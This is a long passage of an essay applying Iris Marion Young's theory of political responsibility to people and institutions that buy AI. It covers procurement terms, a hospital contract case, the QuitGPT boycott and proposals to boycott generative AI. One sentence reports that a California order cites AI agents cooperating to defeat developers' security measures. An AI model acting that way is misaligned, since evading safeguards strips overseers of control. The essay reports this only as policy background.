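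## What does the model ask of different kinds of buyers?

A member of a university's purchasing committee can do things about AI that a student with a $20 subscription cannot, and Young allowed for such differences. According to the Carnegie Council, she listed four parameters at her 2004 talk to help people decide what to do when "one cannot do everything about all things": power, privilege, interest and collective ability. She used them as aids to judgement and gave no formula for combining them.

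Power is the capacity to influence the process. In her 2004 article, Young gives the example of Gap and Benetton. They are large enough to contract directly with small manufacturers, so it makes sense to expect their senior managers to take responsibility for working conditions. Someone without time to address every injustice should concentrate on those she can influence most. But powerful organisations often gain from leaving things as they are, so Young thought that weaker agents should pressure them.

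Many people have privilege without power. North American students and European office workers who buy sweatshop shirts have almost no say in how the factories run, but they are much better off than the workers and could adapt to a change in the industry without serious hardship. Young argued that this privilege, rather than any blame, gives them a special responsibility to contribute to organised efforts.

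Garment workers have the strongest interest in change, and their conditions are unlikely to improve unless they organise to demand improvements and check that these happen. People have collective ability if they can draw on an existing group, even if they lack power and privilege themselves. For example, a student cannot make Nike do anything, but she may belong to a campus group that can organise hundreds of others.

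Young's 2004 article adds advice on choosing between causes. Widespread and lasting violations of basic rights should come before lesser injustices. It also helps to start with connections people can trace through their own workplace, city or church. Young warned that people who start this way may neglect a severe injustice because they have not seen, or have chosen not to see, their connection to it.

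Young's 2006 essay covers the responsibilities of organisations as well as people. Its abstract refers to moral agents "whether individual or institutional". She never applied the parameters to AI buyers, so the duties described here extend her view.

### The individual subscriber

A person who pays $20 a month has almost no power over a developer. If she lives in a rich country, she usually has some privilege, because she could tolerate a slower or more expensive product. Interest varies considerably among such buyers. A freelance translator who has lost half her clients to AI has a strong interest in how the industry develops, and she knows things about its effects that the developer's managers do not.

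For most subscribers, the parameters favour acting through the groups they belong to over acting as individual customers of the developer. McKeown extends Young's theory in this direction, arguing that people's responsibility for justice involves taking part in global civil society, the associations and campaigns that work across borders and outside government. A subscriber could ask her union to negotiate over AI at work, or help an organisation that supports data annotators. Young's advice to begin with traceable connections would also lead her to her employer, whose AI licence probably costs far more than her own subscription.

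It is fair to ask whether subscribers should have a list of duties at all. An article in Tech Policy Press raises the concern that companies and governments escape scrutiny when responsibility falls on users. Sam Altman told a US Senate hearing that OpenAI wanted to give adults freedom and to "trust them to be responsible with the tool". When a disclaimer under a chatbot tells people to check important information, it leaves them to catch the product's mistakes. The article's most serious argument is that public attention is limited, and research on climate change suggests that talk about personal conduct crowds out talk about political remedies. The article cites Matej Cíbik, who argues that campaigns against slavery did better when they aimed to abolish slavery than when they aimed to free slaves, because the first aim directed people to legislation rather than to individual owners.

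In Young's theory, a subscriber's responsibility does not reduce the developer's. That does not answer the argument about attention, which concerns what people hear rather than what the theory implies. The research is about another subject, and it may apply less to advice about joining a union than to advice about recycling. Still, it suggests a sensible rule that anything asked of a subscriber should end in a demand on a developer, an employer or a government. Asking subscribers to find out what safety conditions their employer attached to its licence meets this rule, but asking them to use AI less does not.

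### The large company

An enterprise customer has the most power just before it signs or renews a contract. When Anthropic offers a discount for a multi-year commitment, for example, the customer could also ask for safety conditions.

The company has the power to influence the developer but little interest of its own in a slower or more careful AI race, because better models cut its costs and much of the harm would fall on other people. It will ask unprompted for agents that do not delete its files. Under Young's model, it should use the same leverage for people outside the contract, for instance by asking what the developer's suppliers pay annotators, or whether anyone independent has tested the AI model for dangers to the public.

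Not every business has this leverage. *GSA's New AI Clause*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts of draft rules for US federal contracts, describes a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company gets its underlying model from an AI provider on click-through terms it cannot negotiate. It has a government customer and a skilled staff, but its best chance of influencing the provider is through a trade association, so collective ability matters more than power for a company like this.

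Even a powerful company may have nobody whose job includes dealing with injustices in production. At Young's 2004 talk, a participant who worked for IBM said she knew of no part of the company with that mandate, and guessed that the staff who managed the brand's image handled such injustices. Young replied that some corporations had offices for ethics or social responsibility, but that the pressure to act mostly came from outside.

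Her article explains why this is so common. A clothing retailer's spokeswoman issues statements of concern, its lawyer makes sure the contracts are legal everywhere, and its sales clerk flatters the customer in the fitting room. All of them do their jobs well, but no one has the job of protecting workers who try to organise a union in a hidden factory. A company that buys AI probably has people who check the price, the security and the handling of personal data, but nobody who asks how the contract affects annotators or the race. Under the model, giving someone that task would be among the company's first responsibilities.

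### The university or city

The parameters align most closely for universities and cities. These institutions have some power as bulk buyers, their members are often privileged, and they contain organised groups that can press them to act. Anti-sweatshop campaigners demanded that universities, other bulk buyers and large retailers identify the factories their goods came from, and Young thought this had some success in making the market less anonymous. Milwaukee's 2003 ordinance went further by making labour rights a condition for supplying clothes to city staff. Young mentions it only as an example of the movement's claims on institutions and does not report its effects on any factory.

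The ordinance is still a useful precedent because it covered suppliers' conduct abroad. A city council in Wisconsin cannot pass labour laws for the Philippines, but it can refuse to buy from a supplier that breaks certain standards there. An American city that buys AI could likewise set conditions on the pay of annotators in Nairobi, whom American labour law presumably does not protect.

Universities had another advantage in the clothing trade, because they sold shirts bearing their names and could refuse to let a manufacturer use them. An AI contract involves no such licence, but developers like to name respected customers to investors, and a university can make its permission conditional on answers about safety and labour. This costs the university nothing and gives it a source of leverage besides the small sum it pays.

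### A government that buys and regulates

A national government has more power over AI than any other buyer, because it can legislate terms that other buyers have to negotiate. Its interests are also the most mixed, since it wants both safety for its people and capable AI for its armed forces and economy.

A government can use its power as a customer to press a developer to loosen its restrictions. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes a dispute in which the US Department of Defense reportedly insisted that Anthropic let it use the company's model for "all lawful purposes". The government then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

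Around the same time, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, drafted standard terms for AI contracts. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contracting officers to include these terms in every solicitation and contract for AI. According to Baker Botts, the draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's system "for any lawful Government purpose" and took precedence over conflicting commercial terms. The firm concluded that the draft would override suppliers' own safety policies.

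A respectable argument for the government's position is that law, rather than a supplier's terms of service, should decide what public agencies may do, because voters can remove a government but not a company's board. The argument is weaker when a developer forbids a dangerous use that no statute yet covers, because a licence for every lawful purpose then removes the only restriction on that use.

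In June 2026 the GSA proposed a narrower clause on safeguarding data in large language models. It pulled back from the sweeping licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also let suppliers leave trade secrets out of the documentation they must provide, and it required the government to give them written notice and a chance to correct a fault before ending a contract for cause. In October, Robles's *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (2026) reported that the final language included changes some industry groups had requested and would take effect on October 19.

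Organised suppliers helped to write the largest public buyer's terms for purchasing AI. This is collective ability in Young's sense, and other buyers, unions or patients' groups could have used the same public comment period.

American states have come closer to what Young's model would require. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) calls procurement the first line of defence for responsible AI in the public sector. California has had guidelines for buying AI since a 2023 executive order, and in March 2026 its governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his administration to ensure that AI procurement protects civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. These measures mostly protect people whom the state's own use of AI might harm.

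In September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) raised the risk of catastrophic harm. It cites apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat developers' security measures. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that the order directs agencies to draft safety rules that include a "kill switch", a means of shutting a model down. Newsom vetoed a bill with such a requirement in 2024.

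Oregon's order of September 23 is the nearest current equivalent to Milwaukee's ordinance. It sets procurement and safety standards specifically for frontier models that the state government uses. In *Gov. Tina Kotek orders new AI safety standards for Oregon state agencies*, Porter (2026) links the order to the lack of federal action. Both orders are too recent for anyone to know whether developers will change their practices for everyone or only the products they sell to these states. A state with a small AI budget has little to offer developers in return for changes. California has more influence than its spending suggests because it can legislate for the AI companies based there, which by its own count include 32 of the 50 leading private ones.

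A government that regulates also has powers that no customer has. Teale's *Governors take major actions on AI* (2026) reports that Virginia's governor tightened standards for data centres in the same month. A government that only negotiated good terms for its own departments would be acting like a large company and leaving most of its power unused.

### Working through one's roles

Young's parameters may still leave a reader unsure what to do. In *What is My Role in Changing the System?* (2018), the philosopher Robin Zheng finds them very useful but thinks Young's theory leaves too much open. Zheng points out that one person may have power over one injustice, benefit from another and suffer from a third. Young also says little about how ordinary people's actions lead to structural change, beyond putting pressure on powerful agents, who are themselves constrained.

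Zheng proposes that people are responsible for structural injustice through their social roles, such as parent, colleague, teacher or citizen. A social role is a set of expectations about how someone will and should act that apply to her because of her relationships with others. People maintain these expectations by rewarding those who meet them and criticising those who do not. Each person also has a role-ideal, her own idea of how to perform the role well. A good teacher, for example, goes beyond her job description by asking which courses are missing and what makes it hard for her students to learn. When she acts on the answers, she pushes the boundaries of her role a little.

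Zheng argues that because a structure consists of many roles that fit together, changing how one person performs a role changes part of the structure. It can also make it easier for others to change how they perform their roles. For example, a sympathetic university dean has more room to act when she can point to an open letter from the faculty, student protests and letters from alumni.

Young considered grounding responsibility in roles but rejected the idea, because existing roles help to preserve an unjust system and give people an excuse for carrying on as before. The spokeswoman and the lawyer in her article are examples. Zheng accepts that roles have this effect but argues that this makes them useful, because whatever keeps a structure in place can also help to change it.

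Little is expected of an AI subscriber beyond paying and obeying the terms of use. Much more is expected of a nurse, a purchasing manager or a school governor, and specific people have to listen to her. Zheng's proposal therefore gives people reason to focus on the AI that their workplace or school buys. Young's advice about traceable connections does much the same, but Zheng's proposal is more precise about whom to approach and with what authority.

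Zheng's theory does not specify what buyers should ask for. One purchasing manager may believe that a good purchasing manager gets the best model at the lowest price, while another may believe that a good one also considers the people the purchase affects. An engineer at a frontier developer may sincerely think that a good engineer helps her company win. Zheng concedes that people can reshape their roles in ways that increase injustice, and says that a theory of responsibility can require people to have such disagreements but cannot settle them. This limit is reasonable, but it means that a buyer needs some view about what would make the industry safer or fairer before either Zheng's theory or Young's is of much use to her.

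### A hospital group renews its contract

Suppose a group of twelve hospitals pays a frontier developer $2 million a year for AI agents that draft letters to patients, book appointments and prepare insurance claims. The contract ends in six months. The group is satisfied with the agents, which save its staff a lot of typing, but some of its doctors are worried about the AI race and want the new contract to reflect that concern.

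At this price the group has some power. If Anthropic were the supplier, the group would be among the roughly 2,000 customers that spend more than $1 million a year, and a salesperson would want to keep it. But it would provide only about 1/34,000 of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic would not retrain a model to please it. The group's collective ability is greater, because hospitals often buy supplies through joint purchasing organisations, and their doctors and nurses have professional bodies that governments consult.

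The doctors want the developer to report serious incidents, have somebody outside the company test its models, and follow a published safety framework, which explains what dangers the developer tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. How much the group can achieve depends on who joins it, as the following table shows.

| | The group alone | With other hospitals | Only by law |
|---|---|---|---|
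| Safety framework | A contract term that lets the group leave without penalty if the developer breaks its own framework | An agreed minimum that any framework must contain | Penalties for breaking a framework, whoever the customers are |
| Incident reports | Prompt notice of incidents involving the model the group uses | A shared register, so that one hospital learns from another's incident | Reports of incidents inside the developer that affect no customer |
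| Outside testing | A summary of past tests, and a trial of the agents on invented patient records | One test that all the hospitals accept and pay for together | Testing before release, with power to stop the release |

The requests in the left-hand column are easy for the developer to meet, so it might well agree to them. Some may overlap with California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, which already requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). But those reports go to the state, and breaking a framework does not by itself release a hospital from its contract. With the new term, a developer that broke its framework would also lose a customer.

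A developer loses more sales by refusing a group of buyers than by refusing one. If fifty hospitals each send their own questionnaire, the developer will write fifty sets of answers and change nothing else. If they agree on one standard, the developer can meet it once and sell to all of them. Six groups of this size would together spend $12 million a year, as much as one of Anthropic's 250 or so largest customers. The hospitals could also jointly fund a more thorough test than any of them would pay for alone.

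Even a large alliance of hospitals could not do what is in the right-hand column. A contract covers the product the customer buys, not a more capable model that the developer uses only in its own research, and it does not bind a rival whose customers ask for nothing. Those gaps matter most for catastrophic harm. Notice of incidents mainly protects the hospitals' patients. Testing that can stop a release might protect everybody, but it is the condition a hospital is least able to secure.

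The group can still help to bring such a law about by lobbying for AI testing, as hospitals do over drug prices and staffing. Law can also strengthen purchasing. In September 2026, California created a system for certifying independent organisations that check AI models for safety risks. A hospital that didn't know whom to trust with a test could require one by a certified organisation and leave the state to judge that organisation's competence. California's legislation has also grown beyond frontier safety. According to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), Newsom signed further protections for workers at the end of that month. But a hospital that cares about annotators abroad would probably have to rely on its contract, as Milwaukee did.

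Zheng's proposal helps decide who in the hospital does what. The purchasing manager can put the three requests into the tender. This will be easier if the doctors have signed a letter asking for them, as it is for the dean in Zheng's example. A nurse can record the mistakes the agents make, and the manager can use that record in negotiations. Before approving the contract, a board member can ask whether anyone put the requests to the developer and how it replied. None of them needs to become an expert on AI risk, but one of them should probably consult an expert.

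If the developer refuses everything, the group could sign for one year instead of three and tell other hospitals what happened. It could also switch suppliers, although that helps only if the new one is better. The doctors would have failed in their responsibility if the group then dropped the subject without trying the purchasing organisation and the legislature, but not merely because the developer refused.

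### Why reform the industry and not simply leave it?

The hospital group in this example keeps buying AI. Young would not think this makes its effort a compromise, though some of its doctors may. She held that because it is nearly impossible to withdraw from the structures that produce injustice, the responsibility "can only be taken up". That fits a hospital whose suppliers, insurers and staff all use AI.

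Young described the task as changing the incentives and constraints in the clothing trade, or how its benefits are distributed, while people continue to buy and sell clothes. Garment workers wanted better jobs, and they would have lost the jobs they had if sales collapsed. Data annotators are in the same position. A buyer that remains a customer can also keep negotiating with its supplier. Patients may benefit from AI, so a hospital that stopped using it could deprive them of that benefit even though they have no part in the decision.

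AI differs from clothing in one respect, however. The activists outside the Disney store objected to how the shirts were made, not how many were made. People who fear the AI race object partly to its speed, and every renewed contract helps fund faster development. A hospital could win all three of its requests, then double its spending out of relief and so speed up the race. Young's preference for reform therefore applies almost unchanged to AI's distributive harms, such as the treatment of annotators. To avoid adding to the race, a buyer who stays should also watch how much it buys. Sharma's test of whether a smaller, specialised model would do is useful here, since tasks such as booking an appointment don't require the most capable model.

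Young did not rule out organised boycotts. Her objection was to withdrawal as a private act, after which a person considers the matter closed.

### How much is enough?

The purchasing manager has a family and forty other contracts to renew. She also buys clothes, eats food that badly paid workers have picked, and lives in a city with a housing shortage. If Young's model makes her responsible for changing all these processes, she seems to have more responsibilities than anyone can meet.

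Young took this objection seriously but did not fully accept it. She thought that part of the purpose of thinking about structural injustice is to question the comfortable assumption that justice should not demand much of decent, law-abiding people. There are more harms than anyone can respond to, but feeling overwhelmed by them is no reason to limit moral claims to what suits us. She also thought it unreasonable to expect each person to right every wrong. People have to work together to make better institutions, and they can divide the labour according to their positions, skills and other responsibilities. If a promising movement already exists, that can be a reason to choose its cause over another.

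Her other reply is that a responsibility, unlike a duty, leaves people discretion, an idea she took from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. The purchasing manager may decide that she can do more good with the AI contract than with the hospital's uniforms this year, and nobody can accuse her of breaking a rule. (Whether a danger that could arrive suddenly leaves room for so much choice is another matter.)

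Zheng is right that the parameters still don't specify how much time, effort and money a person owes. She proposes that people take injustice into account in decisions they already have to make. Parents choosing a school, for example, might consider neighbourhoods they would otherwise have ignored, while remaining free to weigh this against everything else that matters to them. The approach is demanding because it applies to every role a person has, but each decision takes only a little longer. It suits the manager well because she has to write the tender anyway, but it suits a subscriber less well because most of what she could do about AI is outside what she already does.

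Discretion also gives people less freedom than they may hope. Young took from the philosopher Robert Goodin the idea that responsibility concerns outcomes, so someone can follow all the rules and still not have met her responsibility if she could feasibly have achieved more. Goodin adds that when others neglect their share, a person may have to do some of it for them. If the manager sends the developer a questionnaire, files the answers and renews the contract on the old terms, she has used her discretion and completed a task. But she has not yet met her responsibility unless she had no realistic way to achieve more.

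## What have organised customers achieved?

Young advised people to act together because one shopper can change little. The advice is useful only if organised customers can change how an industry behaves. Economists have measured how the anti-sweatshop campaigns affected wages and jobs in the clothing trade. AI has had one large boycott, and the evidence about it comes mostly from app statistics, company figures and the organisers' counts.

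### Wages in Indonesian factories

In the 1990s, activists campaigned against conditions in the Indonesian factories that made goods for Nike, Reebok, Adidas and other brands. Wages there rose sharply, but the Indonesian government was also raising the minimum wage, so simply comparing pay before and after the campaigns would overstate the activists' effect. *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010) therefore tests whether pay at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the regions or sectors that activists targeted grew faster than at other firms once the campaigns had begun. The minimum wage applied to all firms in all regions, so it cannot easily explain why pay grew faster at the targeted firms.

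The two economists found that the campaigns led to large increases in real (inflation-adjusted) wages. An earlier working paper by Harrison and Scorse puts the rise at 50% for unskilled workers at targeted plants, but that figure combines the effects of the campaigns and the minimum wage.

*Improving the conditions of workers* (Harrison and Scorse, 2005) examines whether higher pay led to job losses. It finds that the minimum wage reduced unskilled employment by as much as 10 percentage points across manufacturing, but that the campaigns had no significant effect on employment in textiles, footwear and clothing. However, targeted firms invested less and earned lower profits, smaller plants became more likely to close, and some plants probably left Indonesia. Surviving plants hired enough people to make up for the lost jobs, but not necessarily the women whose factories had closed.

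AI buyers should be careful about what they infer from this. Demand for Indonesian clothing and shoes was growing, which helped factories keep hiring while their labour costs rose. The 2005 article uses data from 1990 to 1996, too short a period to show whether the gains lasted. Young cared just as much about beatings and the freedom to join a union, which are harder to measure than wages. Wage data also can't show whether the brands gave way because they feared losing customers or disliked the publicity. Still, the article is good evidence that public pressure on brands can raise workers' pay a great deal without reducing total employment.

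### The QuitGPT boycott

QuitGPT began early in 2026 as a protest against OpenAI's political connections. Its organisers explain its origins in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a non-profit that helps technology workers disclose information. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given millions of dollars to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. The organisers thought this should have been a huge story, and their first Instagram post about it drew 20 million views. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that other people joined because the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, screened job applicants' résumés with a tool built on an OpenAI model. On its website, QuitGPT said it wanted to "make an example of ChatGPT" so that other chief executives would think twice before supporting Trump.

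The campaign grew much larger at the end of February because of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic would not supply its model for military use without guarantees against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and stood to lose a $200 million contract. Talks failed on February 27. Within hours, OpenAI announced that it had agreed to supply its models for use on the Pentagon's classified networks.

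OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, quotes the main terms. The contract let the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes" and cited existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI would run the models only in its cloud, keep its own safety systems on and have security-cleared staff involved. To many critics, this looked like the deal Anthropic had just refused.

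News outlets reported rapidly growing numbers of boycotters, but the numbers covered more than cancelled subscriptions.

| Stage of the campaign | Count | What the organisers included |
|---|---|---|
| February, before the Pentagon deal | 17,000 | Pledges on the website from people who had cancelled or would cancel |
| Days after the deal | 1.5 million | People who cancelled, shared boycott messages or signed up on the website |
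| Early March | 2.5 million | People who cancelled, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott |
| June | 4 million | Website signatures, share counts on social media and app usage data |

The two middle descriptions come from Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* and FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, and the last from Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. Someone who shared a post and kept paying could therefore count as a participant. Some coverage did not distinguish taking part from leaving, such as the Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal*, which reported that 2.5 million users had already left.

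The organisers estimated that they had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations, less than 5% of the 4.5 million supporters they claimed by then. Psst.org did not verify either number. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscriptions bring in $48 million a year. The organisers also said the cancellations had cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, but its shares did not trade publicly, so nobody could have observed such a fall.

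App data provide more independent evidence. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, uses estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. On Saturday, February 28, removals of the ChatGPT app in the United States rose by 295% from the previous day. One-star reviews rose by 775%. Removals stayed far above their usual level for the next three days. An app removal is weaker evidence than a cancellation, because deleting an app does not end a subscription and many people use ChatGPT in a browser.

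Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, reached first place in Apple's US App Store that Saturday. It had been 124th a month earlier, but most of the climb came before the talks collapsed. By February 22 it was already about 20 places from the top. On March 2 it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 American adults for the research group Epoch AI between March 3 and 6, at the height of the boycott. In the previous week, 31% had used ChatGPT and 3% had used Claude, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

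### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI revised the agreement within three days. Mills reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, approached a senior Pentagon official about reworking the contract, and that the two sides agreed on new language but had not yet formally signed it. Altman told staff that announcing the deal so fast "just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

The most important addition to the contract concerned data that the government buys. Agencies can purchase phone locations or browsing records from commercial brokers and use them to follow people. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that OpenAI's head of national security partnerships had said over the weekend that the company could not protect against a government agency buying such datasets. By Monday, the new terms ruled out deliberate tracking of Americans, including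 with purchased data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement.

This was a real but limited concession on a point critics had pressed. The new terms forbid "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so an agency might argue that what it collected was incidental. OpenAI kept the phrase "all lawful purposes" and announced no change to the terms on weapons. Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had pointed out that the Pentagon can change its own weapons policies whenever it wants, and that outsiders cannot judge the limits without reading the whole contract. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled messages that week raised further questions about how far it would go to please the government.

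It is also hard to know how much of the concession customers won. Many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and Leo Gao, an OpenAI safety researcher, publicly called the original safeguards "window dressing". Another researcher, Noam Brown, said in a statement quoted by TechRadar that it had become clear over the weekend that the first version left legitimate questions unanswered, especially about legal forms of surveillance using AI. The timing suggests that lost revenue was not the cause, because OpenAI could have recorded at most a few days' cancellations before it acted. Customers probably mattered because they added to the public embarrassment that employees, lawyers and journalists were also causing OpenAI.

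### What happened to ChatGPT afterwards

ChatGPT kept growing despite the boycott. It had more than 900 million weekly users in February and close to a billion by July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). By early November it had 1.2 billion, as Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reports from an interview with OpenAI's Adam Fry. The number of paying users grew faster, from more than 50 million personal subscribers and 9 million paying business users in February to more than 100 million paying users in December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

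OpenAI's revenue grew slowly that spring by industry standards. Dina reports that it rose 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, but was lower than Anthropic's for the first time. The estimated 200,000 lost subscriptions would have been worth $12 million a quarter, less than 0.2% of that revenue. Other explanations fit better than the boycott. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) attributed the company's missed sales targets to Anthropic's gains among programmers and businesses, and The Decoder also pointed to the growth of Google's chatbot, Gemini. Both mentioned that OpenAI had trouble keeping subscribers, so the boycott may have done some damage. But OpenAI had already missed a target for the end of 2025, before QuitGPT had grown to any real size.

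At most, the campaign seems to have slowed OpenAI's growth slightly. OpenAI could find out more by using Harrison and Scorse's method to compare the change in cancellations after February 28 in places where the boycott was big news with the change in similar places where few people heard of it.

### Does switching developers help?

Farrant reports that QuitGPT recommended some smaller, privacy-focused chatbots as well as Claude and Gemini. A subscriber who switched to Claude or Gemini moved her $20 from one frontier developer to another. She punished OpenAI but did not reduce demand for frontier AI. This substitution problem limits what any boycott of a single developer can do about the AI race.

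Even a far more successful boycott of OpenAI could have left total spending on AI unchanged. Going by the growth rates the companies reported, OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $10 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and about $18 billion in the second, the quarter after the boycott surged. Anthropic's revenue includes sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them, but correcting for this could not plausibly turn the rise into a fall. Nearly all of the increase must have come from customers who had nothing to do with QuitGPT.

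Switching might even speed up the race, because a developer that loses customers tries to win them back. Dina reports that OpenAI regained momentum with new models, aggressive price cuts and a bigger push into AI agents. OpenAI was responding mainly to competition for business customers, but a large consumer boycott would give it the same incentive.

Anti-sweatshop campaigners had less reason to worry about customers switching to a competitor. If shoppers left Nike for a brand that treated workers better, workers could gain even if total sales stayed the same. QuitGPT's demands likewise did not depend on reducing total sales. It asked OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, and asked the company to refuse mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. Its organisers say they are not against AI. Switching is therefore a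 problem for using such a boycott to slow the AI race, but not for QuitGPT's own demands.

Defenders of switching can reply that if customers reward caution, developers will compete on it and copy their more cautious rivals. OpenAI's public defence of its Pentagon deal gives this some support. The company claimed that its contract had more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's, and it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Customers can also make up part of what a developer loses by refusing a powerful buyer. Replacing a $200 million contract would take about 833,000 people each paying $240 for a year, a small fraction of those who pay for chatbots.

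However, a developer cannot easily tell why a customer chose its product. Someone who downloaded Claude that weekend may have admired Anthropic's stand, or may have seen the app at the top of the charts. The stand also concerned how the military uses AI, not how quickly companies build it. Anthropic could spend the extra revenue on training a stronger model, and customers did not express any objection to that by downloading Claude.

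Some people doubt that any frontier developer deserves the reward. In September, Anthropic employee Evan Hubinger wrote publicly that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for ensuring that AI far more capable than people does what people want. If he is right, a customer who switches to Anthropic is paying a more careful company to do something extremely dangerous. Switching can still be the best choice for a hospital that is going to buy AI anyway. But the company's greater care is a poor reason for customers to buy more AI than they need, or to think that switching has settled their responsibility.

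### Refusing all generative AI

One way around the substitution problem is to boycott every developer at once. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the industry, proposes this in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026) and quotes Hubinger's statement in support. He argues that frontier developers are knowingly doing something dangerous and irreversible without the public's consent. He also argues that they are already causing harm and have no serious plan for limiting the risks, and that the US government is too close to them to supply one. He concludes that the public has to act because nobody else will.

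Marcus does not share Hubinger's fear of extinction. He thinks people are too widespread and resilient for machines to wipe out. He worries about smaller catastrophes, such as an engineered pathogen, a war that disinformation starts or worsens, or an attack on critical infrastructure. He thinks the trouble with current AI is that it is unreliable, rather than too clever, because it relies on probabilistic language models that sometimes go badly wrong without warning.

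He therefore wants companies to stop building, or at least deploying, what he calls incorrigible AI, meaning AI that people cannot trust to follow their instructions and values. The boycott could end once developers "get their house in order", either by making language models reliable or by returning to methods that behave predictably. He calls the boycott a last resort and would prefer government action. But he testified to the US Senate more than three years earlier, when senators seemed eager to legislate, and he complains that they have put nothing substantial to a vote since.

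Marcus expects the objection that China will carry on whatever American customers do, and answers that it is time to make a deal with China. The aim is reasonable, and rival states have agreed to limit dangerous weapons before. But only governments can make such a deal, and Marcus has just said that he has lost faith in his own. His answer therefore works only if the boycott is also a political campaign. A mass boycott might push politicians towards negotiation by showing that voters care. If it merely weakened American developers while Chinese ones kept their customers, it could instead make Washington more anxious about falling behind.

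Three months earlier, Alice Cecile, a programmer and former ecologist, had argued in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* (2026) that refusal would fail. She agrees with much of the case against AI, including concerns about surveillance, displaced workers, exploited labour, propaganda and carbon emissions, though she dismisses the fear of extinction. She understands why some people, whom she calls "AI vegans", don't use it at all. But she argues that people cannot uninvent AI or boycott it out of existence, and can barely regulate it in any way that matters. She writes that such efforts might help but will not "work".

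Whether a boycott works depends largely on what counts as working. A boycott is unlikely to make AI disappear, but the Indonesian campaigns raised wages without ending sweatshops. Marcus asks only for a pause until AI is reliable. Cecile's argument is strongest as a prediction about numbers, and the evidence so far supports it. ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users in the two months before early November, a period that began at about the time Marcus published his essay.

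Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of American adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. Pew surveyed 5,119 members of its standing panel between February 17 and 23, the week before the Pentagon deal and just before the boycott took off. The survey did not measure how many people would give chatbots up.

Cyrus Beschloss, who runs the data marketplace Verb, suggested in October that critics of AI would hesitate if they had to choose between closing all data centres and keeping ChatGPT. TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers* reports the remark and supports it with usage figures, not a poll on that choice. Many people use a product they would drop if others did too, or if a decent substitute existed. A better test would offer a random sample of users different sums to go without chatbots for a month, record how many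 accepted each amount, and check that they stopped. Beschloss may well be right about the result, but his charge of hypocrisy is a weak objection to Young, who sees taking part in a process as a reason to help change it.

QuitGPT's organisers quote the historian Rutger Bregman's view that the most effective boycotts are narrow and easy. Switching from ChatGPT to Claude is both, but it does not reduce demand for frontier AI. Marcus's boycott would reduce that demand, but it is broad, and it would be very hard for a programmer or a translator to join. Customers who want to slow the race have yet to find an action that is easy enough to spread and does more than move money from one developer to another.

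### Joint, public and aimed at rules

Given Young's idea of political responsibility, it is fair to ask whether a campaign's action is joint, public, and aimed at the rules and institutions that produce the injustice, though she gave no checklist for judging campaigns.

The anti-sweatshop movement did well on all of these because its members protested together in public and made demands of universities and cities as well as brands. An AI vegan who quietly abstains does badly, however sincere she is, because she asks nothing of anyone else.

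QuitGPT was a public campaign that went beyond private cancellations. Its organisers rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters, worked with technology workers' groups and helped pupils in Minnesota plan clubs in their high schools. Its weakness was that it made demands of only one company, and OpenAI could have met all of them without any change in the rules for its competitors. Marcus seeks broader change, through a general pause and an international agreement, but an essay is only a call for joint action, and the growth in ChatGPT's use suggests that few people have answered it.

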